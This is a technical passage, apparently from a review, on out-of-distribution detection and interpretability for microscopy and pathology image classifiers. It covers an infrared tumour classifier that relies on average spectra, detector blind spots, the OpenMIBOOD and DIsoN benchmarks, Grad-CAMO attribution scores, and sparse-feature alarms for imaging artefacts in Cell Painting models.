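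A low score doesn't show the cause either. The distance could be the same for an out-of-focus slide, ambiguous data and missing knowledge, but the slide needs rescanning, while the other two need the different remedies described in the first section. Interpretable internal features, which researchers have tried in Cell Painting models, might help distinguish these causes.

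## Infrared tissue classifiers that ignore structure, and what OOD detectors miss

NHP and most OOD detectors compute their scores from a network's internal features, so they can work only if important changes in the image also change those features. The group that developed NHP has since examined a tumour classifier whose features leave out most of the tissue's structure.

### The same tissue in infrared and in H&E

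In *Anatomy of a Failure* (2026), Oh, Kwark and colleagues imaged 51 frozen sections of prostate tissue from 14 patients with an infrared microscope. For each pixel, the microscope measures how strongly the tissue absorbs infrared light at ten chosen wavelengths, or bands. These measurements form a coarse chemical spectrum that depends on the proteins, nucleic acids and lipids present. The team then stained the same sections with H&E, aligned the two sets of images and cut them into 9,639 tiles, each about 1 mm across. About 31% of the tiles were labelled as tumour.

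For each kind of image, they trained a ResNet-50 to separate tumour tiles from the rest. They repeated this for 15 random splits, each with about 70% of the patients in the training set and no patient on both sides of the split.

| Input | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Test AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| H&E | 90.1% | 83.9% | 0.908 |
| Infrared | 87.6% | 76.4% | 0.830 |
| Virtual H&E, made from infrared | 89.5% | 83.2% | 0.894 |

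Each test set had only about four patients, so accuracy varied a lot between splits, and the accuracy confidence intervals for infrared and H&E overlap. The AUROC intervals don't overlap, so the infrared network was probably worse.

The last row rules out the simplest explanation, that the infrared images lack the necessary information. A second network translated them reliably into H&E, and a classifier trained on the translated images did almost as well as one trained on real H&E. The information this classifier used must already have been in the infrared images, by the data processing inequality. Translation from H&E to infrared was less reliable, which suggests that the infrared images contain more information than H&E.

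Without the H&E comparison, nobody would have had much reason to suspect a problem. An accuracy of 76.4% on new patients looks acceptable, although labeling every tile healthy would score about 69%.

### Finding out what the network uses

Oh and colleagues first altered the test images and used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much the network's predictions changed. CARE's developers used the same formula to measure disagreement within an ensemble, but here it compares one network's predictions before and after an alteration. The divergence is 0 if the prediction stays the same and 1 if it goes from certain tumour to certain non-tumour.

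The team changed colour by adding a random amount to each channel, reduced texture by blurring, and disrupted shape by cutting the tile into a grid and shuffling the pieces. In an infrared image, "colour" means the relative strengths of the ten bands. Colour accounted for 79% of the infrared network's total response, shape for 20% and texture for 1%. For the H&E network, each accounted for more than 20%. These shares depend on how strongly the team blurred or shuffled the images, so the 79% means little on its own. The contrast with H&E is more informative because the team tested both networks with the same changes.

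A similar test removed patterns of one size at a time. More than 70% of the infrared network's response came from patterns with fewer than 3.5 cycles across the tile, which are broad gradients at least about 0.3 mm wide. About half of the H&E network's response came from patterns finer than about 20 µm.

In the most convincing test, the team removed spatial detail by shrinking each tile and enlarging it again, then retrained the networks. The extreme case reduced each tile to a single average colour or spectrum. H&E accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points, but infrared accuracy fell by less than half a point, to 76.0%. The infrared network was therefore hardly more accurate with a tile of 256 × 256 pixels than with one bulk measurement of the same tissue.

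The infrared networks trained on full and averaged tiles also tended to be right and wrong on the same tiles, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.62, compared with 0.26 for H&E. The full-resolution network scored about 5 points higher on the training tiles, so it had learned something from the spatial detail, but this didn't help on new patients.

For each layer of the networks, the team also calculated which test images had similar activations, then compared these similarity patterns between layers. The patterns should change with depth in a network that builds up from edges to cells to glands, but they stayed much the same throughout the infrared network. The team then pruned the networks by deleting small weights and, separately, reset whole layers to random values. Both changes harmed the infrared network less, as you'd expect if many of its layers repeat the same work. The pruning and reset results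 are weaker evidence because, as Oh and colleagues point out, damaging a network can also remove misleading features, which hides some of the harm.

Together, the tests show that the network relied almost entirely on the average spectrum. It had enough capacity to learn tissue structure but used little of that capacity.

### Why training stopped at the spectrum

The explanation resembles the earlier example of a bright lamp on Tuesday, in which an easy cue removed most of the training error before the network had learned the harder one. Here the easy cue, the average spectrum, is real biology. It alone classifies 82.6% of the training tiles correctly, which leaves little error to make the network learn glands and nuclei. Average colour in H&E is much less informative, so the H&E network has to learn structure.

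Oh and colleagues tested this by training a separate network on each infrared band. The more useful a band's plain average was, the less its network responded to fine detail. The H&E network relied more on texture for difficult tiles, while the infrared network continued to rely on colour. Leaving the hardest 5% of tiles out of training raised the infrared network's test accuracy by 2.4 points, which suggests that it had fitted those tiles using features that were misleading on other patients.

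Three ways of compressing the ten bands to three gave accuracies between 68.5% and 74.3%, all below the original, so the number of channels was not the cause.

The failure may be specific to this kind of task. Oh and colleagues discuss a study by O'Leary and colleagues in which spatial context helped infrared classification of prostate tissue. That study labelled individual pixels instead of whole tiles, which gave the network much more detailed feedback. An average spectrum also doesn't show where in a tile the tumour lies. The labels in the tile study came from H&E images, which may have favoured the H&E network.

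### Unreliable confidence and limited repairs

A tumour that fills only a small part of a tile barely changes its average spectrum. Suppose tumour tissue absorbs 1.20 units in some band and healthy tissue absorbs 1.00. A tile that is 5% tumour averages 1.01, which is well within the healthy range if healthy tiles vary with a standard deviation of 0.02. The infrared network was indeed much worse than the H&E network at finding small tumours. On tumour tiles, the regions that most influenced its prediction were also less likely to include tumour.

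The infrared classifier's confidence was also less accurate. If a classifier gives 100 tiles a confidence of 80% each and gets 70 right, its confidence is off by 0.10. The average of this gap, called the *expected calibration error*, was 0.16 for infrared and 0.11 for H&E.

The team then calculated eleven standard OOD scores, including the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances. For each score, they withheld the most suspicious tiles and divided the calibration error on the remaining tiles by the error on all tiles. A good score should flag tiles on which the network's confidence is misleading. All eleven did this less well for the infrared network than for the H&E network. Oh and colleagues suggest that unusual tissue often differs in subtle structure, such as the shape of its glands, which the infrared network's features barely capture.

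That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly. None of the test tiles came from a known OOD source, such as a different organ or a rare disease, so the result is about misplaced confidence on new patients, not detection of unfamiliar tissue.

Nineteen general methods for making networks more robust gave only small improvements, with test accuracies from 76.5% to 80.4%. The best was Just Train Twice, which trains one network and then a second with extra weight on the tiles the first got wrong. Methods that discouraged the use of colour had a drawback, because classifiers should partly rely on colour in infrared images. Newer architectures didn't solve the problem either.

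Virtual H&E worked better. Joining the final features of an infrared network and a virtual-H&E network gave 84.7% accuracy, the highest in the study, though the difference from real H&E is well within the uncertainty. Oh and colleagues hope for further gains because the infrared network was the only one to classify about 6% of tiles correctly. Some of that 6% is probably luck, since even a program that called every tile healthy would be right on each healthy tile that the H&E network had mistaken for tumour.

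### Changes that the features discard

Write $\phi(x)$ for the features a network computes from image $x$, and $s$ for any detector that uses only those features. Then

$$\phi(x)=\phi(x')\quad\Longrightarrow\quad s(\phi(x))=s(\phi(x')).$$

Every such detector gives two images the same score if they have the same features. For example, if a network's only feature is the average spectrum, randomly rearranging all the pixels in a tile destroys the glands but leaves that feature unchanged. The Mahalanobis distance, nearest-neighbour distance and softmax probability therefore stay the same too. Cell Q became undetectable in the same way when we deleted the second number of its embedding.

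Real networks are rarely this extreme. The infrared network kept a little spatial information, and some detectors use earlier layers, which may retain information that later layers drop. But the infrared network's first-layer filters were already smoother than the H&E network's, so earlier layers might not help much here.

Before relying on a detector, a laboratory can check for such gaps by blurring or shuffling some ordinary images, or pasting in the kind of structure it is worried about, and seeing whether the detector's scores change. If a shuffled tile still gets a low score, a low score on a new sample is not evidence that the tissue's structure is normal.

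### The Invisible Gorilla Effect

In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) report that OOD detectors are usually better at finding a foreign object when it resembles the part of the image the classifier needs for its task. This is similar to a well-known psychology experiment in which people counting passes between players in white shirts often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit. The study covered 40 detectors and seven benchmarks made from chest X-rays, skin images and photographs of pills and metal nuts, but no microscopy data.

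For the skin benchmark, the team trained classifiers on images without ink marks to separate malignant from benign lesions, then tested whether detectors could recognise images with ink. Red ink is close in colour to the lesions. The table gives the AUROC for three of the detectors.

| Detector | Red ink | Green, purple or black ink |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.698 | 0.687 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.770 | 0.636 |
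| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.857 | 0.701 |

This is surprising, because the ink least like the training images should be the easiest to detect. The missed images mattered because purple ink lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Across the ink and colour-chart tests, detectors that use hidden layers lost an average of 7.1 points of AUROC on dissimilar colours, compared with 1.5 points for those based mainly on the classifier's output. The nearest-neighbour distance still had the highest score of the three on dissimilar ink, so a large drop doesn't necessarily make a detector the worse choice.

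Only 22 images had red ink alone. Anthony and colleagues also chose the best settings separately for each type of artefact, which a laboratory couldn't do for an unknown artefact. The effect disappeared with some choices of layer. To check that the effect didn't come from other differences between the images, they digitally recoloured the colour charts that appear in some skin images. The Mahalanobis distance still detected lesion-coloured charts more easily than black ones, but the gap was small (0.961 against 0.938).

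The X-ray experiment is better evidence about the cause. The team trained one set of classifiers to recognise enlarged hearts in ordinary X-rays, where the heart is bright, and another set on copies in which they had darkened the heart. They then added small squares of varying brightness to the test images. The Mahalanobis distance was better at finding bright squares when the classifiers had been trained on bright hearts, and better at finding dark squares when they had been trained on dark hearts. The squares were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the features the classifiers had learned.

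Unlike in the average-spectrum example, the change does affect these features, but a detector can still miss it, partly because of how it weighs the change. Anthony and colleagues found that differences in artefact colour tended to lie in directions where the embeddings of ordinary images already vary a lot. The squared Mahalanobis distance divides the squared shift along each of these directions by the variance. A shift of 3 therefore adds 36 to the squared distance if the variance is 0.25, but only 1 if the variance is 9.

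Removing the five directions that best separated similar from dissimilar colours on the colour charts raised the Mahalanobis AUROC for dissimilar ink from 0.636 to 0.758 and hardly changed the score for red ink. Removing ten directions lowered the score for red ink to 0.537, close to chance. The method also made one of the five tested detectors worse, and it requires examples of artefacts in different colours.

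The success of this repair suggests that the variance explanation is incomplete. Deleting a direction can't magnify a shift along it, so the ink must also have shifted the features along the remaining directions. Deep SVDD, a detector trained separately from the classifier, showed a similar drop on dissimilar colours, which the classifier's features can't explain.

Nobody has yet shown this effect in microscopy, but if it occurs there, a detector attached to a nucleus classifier might find bright, round debris more easily than a faint smear across the field.

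### A microscopy benchmark

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark with three parts, only one of which uses microscope images. Those images come from MIDOG, a collection of 503 H&E slide images covering seven types of human and dog cancer. The other two parts use brain scans and videos of gallbladder surgery.

The MIDOG classifier sees crops of 50 × 50 pixels and chooses between dividing cells, cells that merely look as though they are dividing, and everything else. Its training images all come from one of the collection's ten groups. Gutbrod and colleagues sort the remaining images by how far they depart from that group:

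- **Covariate-shifted:** two groups that differ mainly in the slide scanner.
- **Near-OOD:** seven groups with other cancers, usually with a different scanner or staining procedure as well.
- **Far-OOD:** cervical cells with a silver-based stain and breast cells with a Pap stain, from two other collections.

In a test of 24 detectors that work on an already trained classifier, the best methods on ordinary photographs were often not the best on medical images. A laboratory therefore can't safely choose a detector by its ranking on photographs.

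Like the tests that Jaeger and colleagues criticised, the benchmark doesn't count the classifier's errors. The label "dividing cell" still applies in a dog tumour, and the classifier may assign it correctly. Gutbrod and colleagues put such images in the near-OOD group because they expect the classifier to be unreliable on them.

### Training a new network for each test image

When existing features leave something out, a detector can learn new ones. *DIsoN* (Wagner, Saha and colleagues, 2025) trains a new network for every test image and measures how easily it can separate that image from the training data. An unusual image should be easy to separate. The method also lets a hospital check an image against a developer's training data without either side sharing its images.

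1. The hospital and the developer both start with a copy of the classifier, with its last layer replaced by one that gives a yes-or-no answer.
2. The developer trains its copy to answer "no" for the training images, and the hospital trains its copy to answer "yes" for the one test image.
3. They average the parameters of the two copies, giving the developer's a weight of 0.8 and the hospital's 0.2, and both continue from the result.
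4. They stop when the combined network has answered "yes" for the test image five times in a row and "no" for at least 85% of the training images.

The score is the number of rounds this takes, and a low number means the image is probably OOD. Wagner and colleagues recommend using only training images of the class that the original classifier predicts for the test image.

They ran it on MIDOG alongside several other detectors. ViM combines the classifier's raw scores with the part of the embedding that lies outside the main directions of the training data. PALM trains the classifier so that the embeddings of each class cluster around a few typical points.

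| Detector | Near-OOD, average AUROC | Far-OOD, average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.552 | 0.811 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.632 | 0.904 |
| ViM | 0.641 | 0.929 |
| PALM | 0.645 | 0.994 |
| DIsoN | 0.690 | 0.983 |

Most of the detectors recognise a completely different stain fairly easily, but none does well on another cancer. DIsoN's near-OOD scores ranged from 0.596 to 0.793, and it was not the best detector in every group. To catch 95% of the near-OOD crops, it would also flag about 81% of the familiar ones, so a laboratory couldn't use it to screen these images automatically. Wagner and colleagues left out the two groups that differ mainly in the scanner, although a new scanner is one of the most likely changes in a pathology department.

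DIsoN also had the highest AUROC on three tasks outside microscopy: finding pacemakers in chest X-rays (0.839), rulers in skin images (0.880) and text in breast ultrasound scans (0.666).

These results fit the idea that new features can reveal what the original ones miss, but they don't isolate that effect. DIsoN also differs from the other detectors in the table by comparing each test image directly with the training images. Wagner and colleagues did not test nearest-neighbour distance, which makes the same comparison using the classifier's existing features. If it had also scored 0.69, learning new features would have added nothing.

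DIsoN can also develop blind spots. During training, it randomly crops, rotates and recolours the images so that the network doesn't just memorise the test image. This raised the AUROC on the skin images by almost 14 points. But a network trained to ignore small changes in colour may also ignore a small difference in stain.

The method takes between 40 seconds and 4 minutes per image. That may be acceptable for a single X-ray, but 10,000 cell crops from one slide would take more than four and a half days, even at 40 seconds each.

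## Sparse features and attribution maps as warning signs in Cell Painting models

An OOD score can show that an image is unusual but not why, so the laboratory still has to find out whether to refocus the microscope, restain the plate or investigate the drug. Oh and colleagues needed a long series of tests to discover that their infrared classifier relied on the average spectrum, and few laboratories could repeat that work for every suspicious plate. Interpretability methods, which describe what a network computes in terms a person can check, might both flag an unusual image and explain what is unusual about it. Researchers have tried two kinds on Cell Painting models, attribution maps that show the image regions behind a prediction and sparse feature dictionaries that split an embedding into recognisable parts.

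### Whether the prediction comes from the cell

An *attribution map* shows how much each part of an image contributed to a network's output. In *Grad-CAMO*, Gopalakrishnan, Ma and Xie (2024) turned such maps into a score for single cells. They used three-dimensional Cell Painting images of Hep G2 liver cancer cells from a study of stavudine, a drug that can damage the liver. They trained a network to predict the dose (zero or one of five concentrations) from a crop centred on one cell, then used the network's internal features to describe that cell.

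Training does not force those features to describe the cell. Every cell in a well received the same dose, so a neighbouring cell, or anything else specific to that well, is an equally good indicator of the dose.

To see what the network used, the team applied Grad-CAM, a standard attribution method. Let $A_c(p)$ be the value of channel $c$ at position $p$ in one of the network's layers, and $Y$ the raw score for the predicted dose. With $N$ positions and $C$ channels, Grad-CAM computes

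$$w_c=\frac{1}{N}\sum_p\frac{\partial Y}{\partial A_c(p)},\qquad G(p)=\max\Big(0,\;\frac{1}{C}\sum_c w_c\,A_c(p)\Big).$$

The weight $w_c$ is large if raising channel $c$ would raise the score, so $G$ is high where the helpful channels are active. After enlarging $G$ to the size of the crop, Grad-CAMO calculates the share of it that falls on the cell:

$$\text{Grad-CAMO}=\frac{\sum_p G(p)\,M(p)}{\sum_p G(p)},$$

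where $M(p)$ is 1 inside the outline that Cellpose drew around the central cell and 0 elsewhere. If the map adds up to 10 and 3 of that lies inside the outline, the score is 0.3.

The network predicted the correct dose for 85% of cells in wells it had not trained on. The average Grad-CAMO score of those cells was only 0.26 (standard deviation 0.34), and 30% of them scored above the team's cut-off of 0.25. Some attribution maps peaked on the central cell, some on a neighbouring cell, and some on background where a person could see nothing useful.

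The background might have contained cues to the dose. Both wells for each dose were in the same row, and the team trained on column 2 and tested on column 3, so any difference in staining or lighting between rows would have helped the model identify the dose as much in testing as in training. The two wells at the lowest dose also held only 4,119 cells between them, compared with 9,313 to 10,182 for every other pair, so emptier surroundings could have identified that dose. The team didn't test either explanation, but it did find that cells clustered by which of four imaging sites in the well they came from, even after it whitened the features using control cells.

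### When the overlap score misleads

Larger cells pass a cut-off of 0.25 more easily. The crops were about 45 µm wide, and nearly all cells spanned the full depth of the crop. A map spread evenly over the crop would score about 0.16 for a round cell 20 µm across and 0.35 for one 30 µm across, so the larger cell would pass even though the map doesn't distinguish it from the background. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues suggest discarding cells with low scores, which would remove roughly 13,000 cells from their data. This could remove more small cells than large ones and distort the measured effect of any drug that shrinks cells. Comparing each score with the share of the crop that the cell occupies would be fairer.

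A high score can also be wrong, because the value at one position in a deep layer depends on a wide area of the image. If a network detected a dim background and stored the result at the central position, the map would peak on the cell and the score would be close to 1. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues also propose rewarding high scores during training, but a network could raise its score by moving information about the background to the centre.

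*Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (Beattie, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) lists Grad-CAM among the attribution methods with known validity problems. A laboratory could run a more direct test by keeping the central cell, replacing its surroundings with those of a cell that received another dose, and checking whether the predicted dose changes. It would also need a control with surroundings from another cell at the same dose, because the cut edges alone might change the prediction.

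Later work on attribution in bioimaging has focused more on discovery than on monitoring. *Visual interpretability of bioimaging deep learning models* (2024) reviews the field and discusses its potential for generating hypotheses. *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) explains a slide classifier's output through tissue concepts instead of pixels. Concepts address a basic limit of attribution maps, which can look the same for a light leak and a clump of debris in the same corner of an image.

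### Splitting an embedding into sparse features

*Dictionary learning* looks for a large set of directions in a network's embedding space such that each embedding is a sum of only a few of them. Donhauser, Ulicna and colleagues (2025), in *Towards scientific discovery with dictionary learning*, applied it to two foundation models for Cell Painting. The models had learned by filling in hidden patches of images. For an embedding $x$ with $d$ entries,

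$$x\approx Wz=\sum_{m=1}^{M}z_m W_m .$$

Each column $W_m$ is a direction, and $z_m$ measures how strongly the corresponding *sparse feature* is present. The dictionary had 8,192 directions, compared with 1,664 entries in the larger model's embeddings, and at most 100 features could be active for any image.

When a dictionary has more directions than the embedding has dimensions, the same embedding can be written in many ways. Suppose the dictionary contains $(1, 0)$ for large nuclei, $(0, 1)$ for coarse texture and $(0.6, 0.8)$ for a light leak. The embedding $(3, 4)$ could be 3 units of large nuclei plus 4 of coarse texture, or 5 units of light leak. A sparse method selects the second description because it needs only one feature.

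The team's algorithm, iterative codebook feature learning (ICFL), works as follows.

1. Subtract the average embedding of the control images, whiten the result as described below, and scale it to length 1.
2. Find the five directions in $W$ that align best with the embedding.
3. Choose the coefficients of these five that leave the smallest squared error, and subtract their sum from the embedding.
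4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the remainder, for 20 rounds in all.
5. Hold the coefficients fixed and adjust $W$ by gradient descent to reduce the remaining error.

The usual alternative to ICFL is a *sparse autoencoder*, which computes all the coefficients in one pass. Subtracting in rounds, as ICFL does, makes weak features easier to find. Suppose an image contains 10 units of "crowded cells" and 1 unit of "light leak", and the dictionary also has a direction for "very crowded cells", which has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with "crowded cells". The image's alignments with these three directions are 10, 1 and 9. A method that picks the two largest at once selects both crowding directions and misses the leak. ICFL with one direction per round would subtract the 10 units of crowding first, leaving only the leak.

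A trained sparse autoencoder can partly avoid this because it learns separate weights for choosing features. But in the team's tests, the "TopK" version, which keeps only the largest coefficients, left 8,026 of its 8,192 features almost unused, compared with 341 for ICFL. To stop directions from becoming near copies of each other, ICFL also checks every 100 training steps for pairs of directions with a similarity above 0.9 and replaces one of each pair with a random direction.

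The whitening in step 1 is the same kind of transformation as sphering. Without it, the dictionary would mostly represent the largest variations, such as those from the cell cycle, which occur in every experiment. With untreated HUVEC cells as controls, whitening made the features more selective.

Whitening could make technical faults easier or harder to find. It shrinks faults that are common among the controls but can magnify a fault along a direction where the controls vary little.

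Donhauser and colleagues mention that some features responded to light leaks or dead cells, but they don't measure how reliably. They looked more closely at a biological feature associated with knocking out genes for adherens junctions, the structures that hold neighbouring cells together. To map where the feature appeared in an image, they compared its direction with the embedding of each 8 × 8 pixel patch. In five images, an expert had judged 93 cells to be affected by the knockout and 31 to look like controls. The map highlighted all 93 affected cells and 4 of the other 31. The five images were among those most strongly correlated with the feature, so results on ordinary images could be worse.

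For several other knockouts, the best-matching patches lay outside the cells, probably because the treatment had left gaps between cells. Grad-CAMO would give such maps a low score, even though cell loss can be a real effect of a treatment.

### Batches are easy for a probe and hard for one feature

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained on a network's embeddings to test what information they contain. Donhauser and colleagues trained probes for five tasks and, for each task, counted the sparse features that were selective for at least one of its labels. A feature's selectivity for a label is the share of images with that label in which it is active, minus the share among all other images. For example, a feature that is active in 30% of the images from one batch and 5% of the rest has a selectivity of 0.25 for that batch.

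| Task | Labels | Balanced accuracy of probe | Features with selectivity above 0.2 | Features above a stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell type | 23 | 97.2% | 455 | 73 |
| Experimental batch | 272 | 87.8% | 77 | 11 |
| siRNA treatment | 1,138 | 51.6% | 141 | 0 |
| Knockout of one gene | 5 | 94.6% | 2 | 0 |
| Functional group of genes | 39 | 32.1% | 37 | 0 |

Balanced accuracy weights every label equally, so random guessing among 272 batches would score about 0.4%. The embeddings clearly contain a lot of information about the batch. The probe couldn't have got its score by recognising cell types, because the team used only HUVEC cells for this task. Yet the 272 batches had only 77 selective features, while the 23 cell types had 455. One feature can mark several batches that share a fault, so these counts don't show how many batches had no selective feature.

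A probe can do well by adding up weak signals, even if no single feature is strongly selective. Suppose two batches differ by 0.2 standard deviations in each of 100 independent features. A rule based on one feature would assign about 54% of images to the right batch. A probe that combined all 100 would assign about 84% correctly, because the batches would differ by 2 standard deviations in the combined score.

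The comparison also favours the probes because they used the average of 36 crops from each well, while the team computed selectivity from the centre crop alone. Averaging reduces variation between cells but keeps the effects of the dye and lamp, which the whole well shares. Batch features might look more selective if the team measured them on whole wells too.

The probe would be poor at flagging new batches. It can only choose among the 272 batches it was trained on, so it would assign a plate from a new batch to one of those. A feature that responds to a particular fault could be more useful, because the same fault can recur in a new batch.

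### An alarm for light leaks

The following procedure illustrates how a laboratory could use such a feature. Donhauser and colleagues did not test it.

1. Rank existing images by the activation of each feature and look at the images at the top. Suppose those for feature 512 all show stray light along one edge. Call it the light-leak feature.
2. Measure its activation in 1,000 images from control wells that have passed inspection, and set the threshold at the 990th smallest value.
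3. Flag every new image above the threshold, and use the feature's map to show where the light seems to be.

Unlike a Mahalanobis distance, this alarm would indicate what to do next, which here is to check the microscope's cover and image the well again. An alarm from a dead-cell feature should lead to a different response, since dead cells may be the effect the screen is meant to find.

If the inspection in step 2 missed leaks in 2% of the control images, the threshold would fall among those images' values, and the alarm would miss about half of all similar leaks. Using many features adds false alarms. With 50 independent features and a false-alarm rate of 1% each, about 40% of good images would trigger at least one alarm. To keep the total near 1%, each feature would need a rate of 0.02%, or 1 image in 5,000, and the laboratory would need many thousands of control images to set the thresholds.

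A leak doesn't always cause an error, so the laboratory also has to find out which alarms predict errors by its classifier. It can again use control wells for this. Suppose the classifier identifies the right siRNA in 80% of control images without an alarm, 78% of those flagged for crowding and 45% of those flagged for a leak. With 100 images in each flagged group, these results support withholding the classifier's output for images flagged for a leak, but not for those flagged for crowding.

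### Detectors and filters built on sparse features

Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested a detector called SAID on photographs. They trained sparse autoencoders on several layers of an image classifier and stored the average features of each class. For a new image, SAID computes the cosine similarity between the image's features and the average for the predicted class, then averages over the layers:

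$$S(x)=\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l\in L}\frac{z_l\cdot\mu_{\hat c,l}}{\lVert z_l\rVert\,\lVert\mu_{\hat c,l}\rVert}.$$

Here $z_l$ holds the image's features in layer $l$, $\mu_{\hat c,l}$ is the average for the predicted class $\hat c$, and $L$ is the set of layers. A low value means the image is probably OOD.

On eight collections of out-of-distribution images, SAID had an average AUROC of 0.924 with a vision transformer, compared with 0.894 for the best of seven other detectors. With a ResNet-50, its lead was only 0.003. Most of the transformer's gain came from images very unlike the training photographs, such as handwritten digits. On the two collections closest to the training images, SAID did about as well as an existing version of the Mahalanobis distance. Cell Painting images affected by a new dye lot or an unusual cell state are probably more comparable to those two collections than to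 handwritten digits.

The test also leaves the light-leak idea largely untested, because SAID compares whole patterns of features and sets no threshold on any single feature. In the transformer's later layers, each image activated 384 of the 2,048 features, too many to read through. Detection improved as the number of features allowed to be active rose to about 448, but a person looking for an explanation would want only a few.

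In *EXPOSE*, a pathology study, Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) used sparse features to remove scanner effects instead of flagging them. They took 8,141 prostate tissue spots, each imaged on two scanners, and split a pathology foundation model's embeddings into 3,840 features. They trained a linear classifier on these features to tell the scanners apart, then set the features ranked highest by weight to zero. Finally, they trained a second classifier on images from one scanner to predict whether the cancer would return within five years. The table shows the second classifier's AUROC.

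| Test images | Original embedding | All sparse features | 256 removed | 3,500 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two scanners used to find the features | 0.684 | 0.693 | 0.696 | 0.692 |
| Four other ways of preparing or imaging tissue, average | 0.614 | 0.609 | 0.610 | 0.622 |
| Thin sections, one of those four | 0.605 | 0.578 | 0.578 | 0.586 |

The gains are small. The best average on unfamiliar images required removing 91% of the features, so part of the improvement may come from fitting a simpler model. On thin sections, every sparse version did worse than the original embedding. The scanner features came from one pair of scanners, and there's no strong reason to expect them to cover a change in section thickness.

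The images that activated the scanner features most strongly also show that many of these features responded to the same tissue regions on both scanners, but more strongly on one. This would make them awkward to use as alarms. Suppose a feature averages 2 on the old scanner and 3 on the new one, with a standard deviation of 1 between patients. A reading of 3 on one slide could mean a new scanner or just more of that tissue. The average of 100 slides would have a standard error of 0.1, so it would reveal the change clearly if the mix of patients had stayed the same.

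Other pathology work relies on people to interpret the features. Witte and colleagues describe an earlier method, ProtoMIL, in which experts identify features for artefacts such as ink and switch them off. They also cite *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models* as evidence that researchers can modify or suppress single features. These studies suggest that some features correspond to recognisable faults, but editing a feature differs from using it to decide which images to trust.

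### Unstable dictionaries and doubtful names

Training a dictionary twice on the same embeddings can produce different features. Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-Cell RNA-seq Foundation Models*, cite several studies in which the features changed with the random start or the dataset. One run might give a single feature for light leaks, while another gives separate features for leaks on the left and right. A laboratory that named only the left feature would miss leaks on the right. Donhauser and colleagues varied the sparsity, model size and learning rate in their follow-up tests, but not the random start.

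Freezing the dictionary keeps an alarm consistent from plate to plate, but it doesn't make the choice of features less arbitrary. A laboratory could train several dictionaries and keep only the features that reappear. Claye and colleagues found a set of concepts that were stable across two datasets of immune cells. The type of dictionary may matter too. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) cites evidence that features from ordinary sparse autoencoders are more consistent between random starts than those from some TopK versions. Beattie and colleagues tested a "Matryoshka" design, which trains small dictionaries nested inside larger ones so that broad features are less likely to split.

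The names given to features can also be wrong. *Learning biologically relevant features in a pathology foundation model using sparse autoencoders* (2024) reported features that each represented one interpretable biological concept. Results were more mixed when Claye and colleagues had an immunologist judge randomly chosen dictionary features and model neurons without knowing which were which. The dictionary features were easier to interpret, but neither the immunologist nor an automatic method could interpret nearly half of them. Yet the dictionaries reproduced the embeddings almost perfectly, so accurate reconstruction is weak evidence that the features have clear meanings.

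Large dictionaries also make accidental matches more likely, because a model with more features has more chances to match a given label. *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026) therefore groups every model's features into the same number of clusters. A laboratory that searches 8,192 features for one that fits a handful of leaky images should test the chosen feature on other images.

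The greatest concern for an alarm is that feature names may be least reliable on unfamiliar images. Karmacharya and colleagues had GPT-5.5, a vision-language model, name each feature from the 25 training images that activated it most. They then asked the model whether the names of the most active features fitted a new image. The names fitted familiar images more often than OOD ones. This measurement is limited because the same model supplied the names and judged them. But if the pattern holds in microscopy, an alarm could correctly flag a problem but give the wrong reason for it.

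Changing the input is a better test of a feature's name than looking at the images that activate it most. Claye and colleagues took cells that activated a feature and replaced the expression of one gene at a time with its value in a similar cell that didn't activate it. A large fall in activation meant that the gene influenced the feature. For the light-leak feature, a laboratory could check that activation rises when stray light is added to clean images but not when the cells themselves are brightened. It would also be useful to test a fluorescent drug, which might trigger the feature without any leak.

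### Faults that have no feature

A dictionary may lack a feature for a fault that was absent from its training images. The usual fallback then is the reconstruction error, $\lVert x-Wz\rVert^2$, which should rise if no combination of features fits the embedding. In the earlier example, the directions for nuclei, texture and light leaks all lie in a plane. If a new fault moves the embedding 5 units out of that plane, the error rises by 25 but no named feature responds, so the laboratory gets a warning that doesn't identify the fault.

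Without the light-leak direction, the dictionary would reconstruct the same embedding $(3, 4)$ as 3 units of large nuclei and 4 of coarse texture, with no error. The laboratory would see an apparent biological effect and no sign of the leak. The same failure can occur with real dictionaries because they have several times more directions than the embedding has dimensions, so the limit on active features may be all that prevents a perfect fit.

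Beattie and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on embeddings from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and applied it to ADE20K, a collection of scenes. The reconstruction error, as a share of the total variation, rose from 0.166 to 0.211, or by 27%. With principal component analysis, a much simpler method with no sparse features, it rose by 22%. Both percentages are averages over whole collections and don't show how well the error would identify a single bad image. But they suggest that a laboratory that wants only this warning may not need a sparse autoencoder.

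The embedding itself may not capture some changes. *Same Encoder, Different Winner* (2026) reports that embeddings from Cell Painting models predict a cell's brightness and texture well but its shape poorly. It does not establish whether the network design, the training images or the training objective is responsible. A dictionary can only extract features from what the embedding contains, so on these models an alarm for stray light is more likely to work than one for misshapen nuclei.
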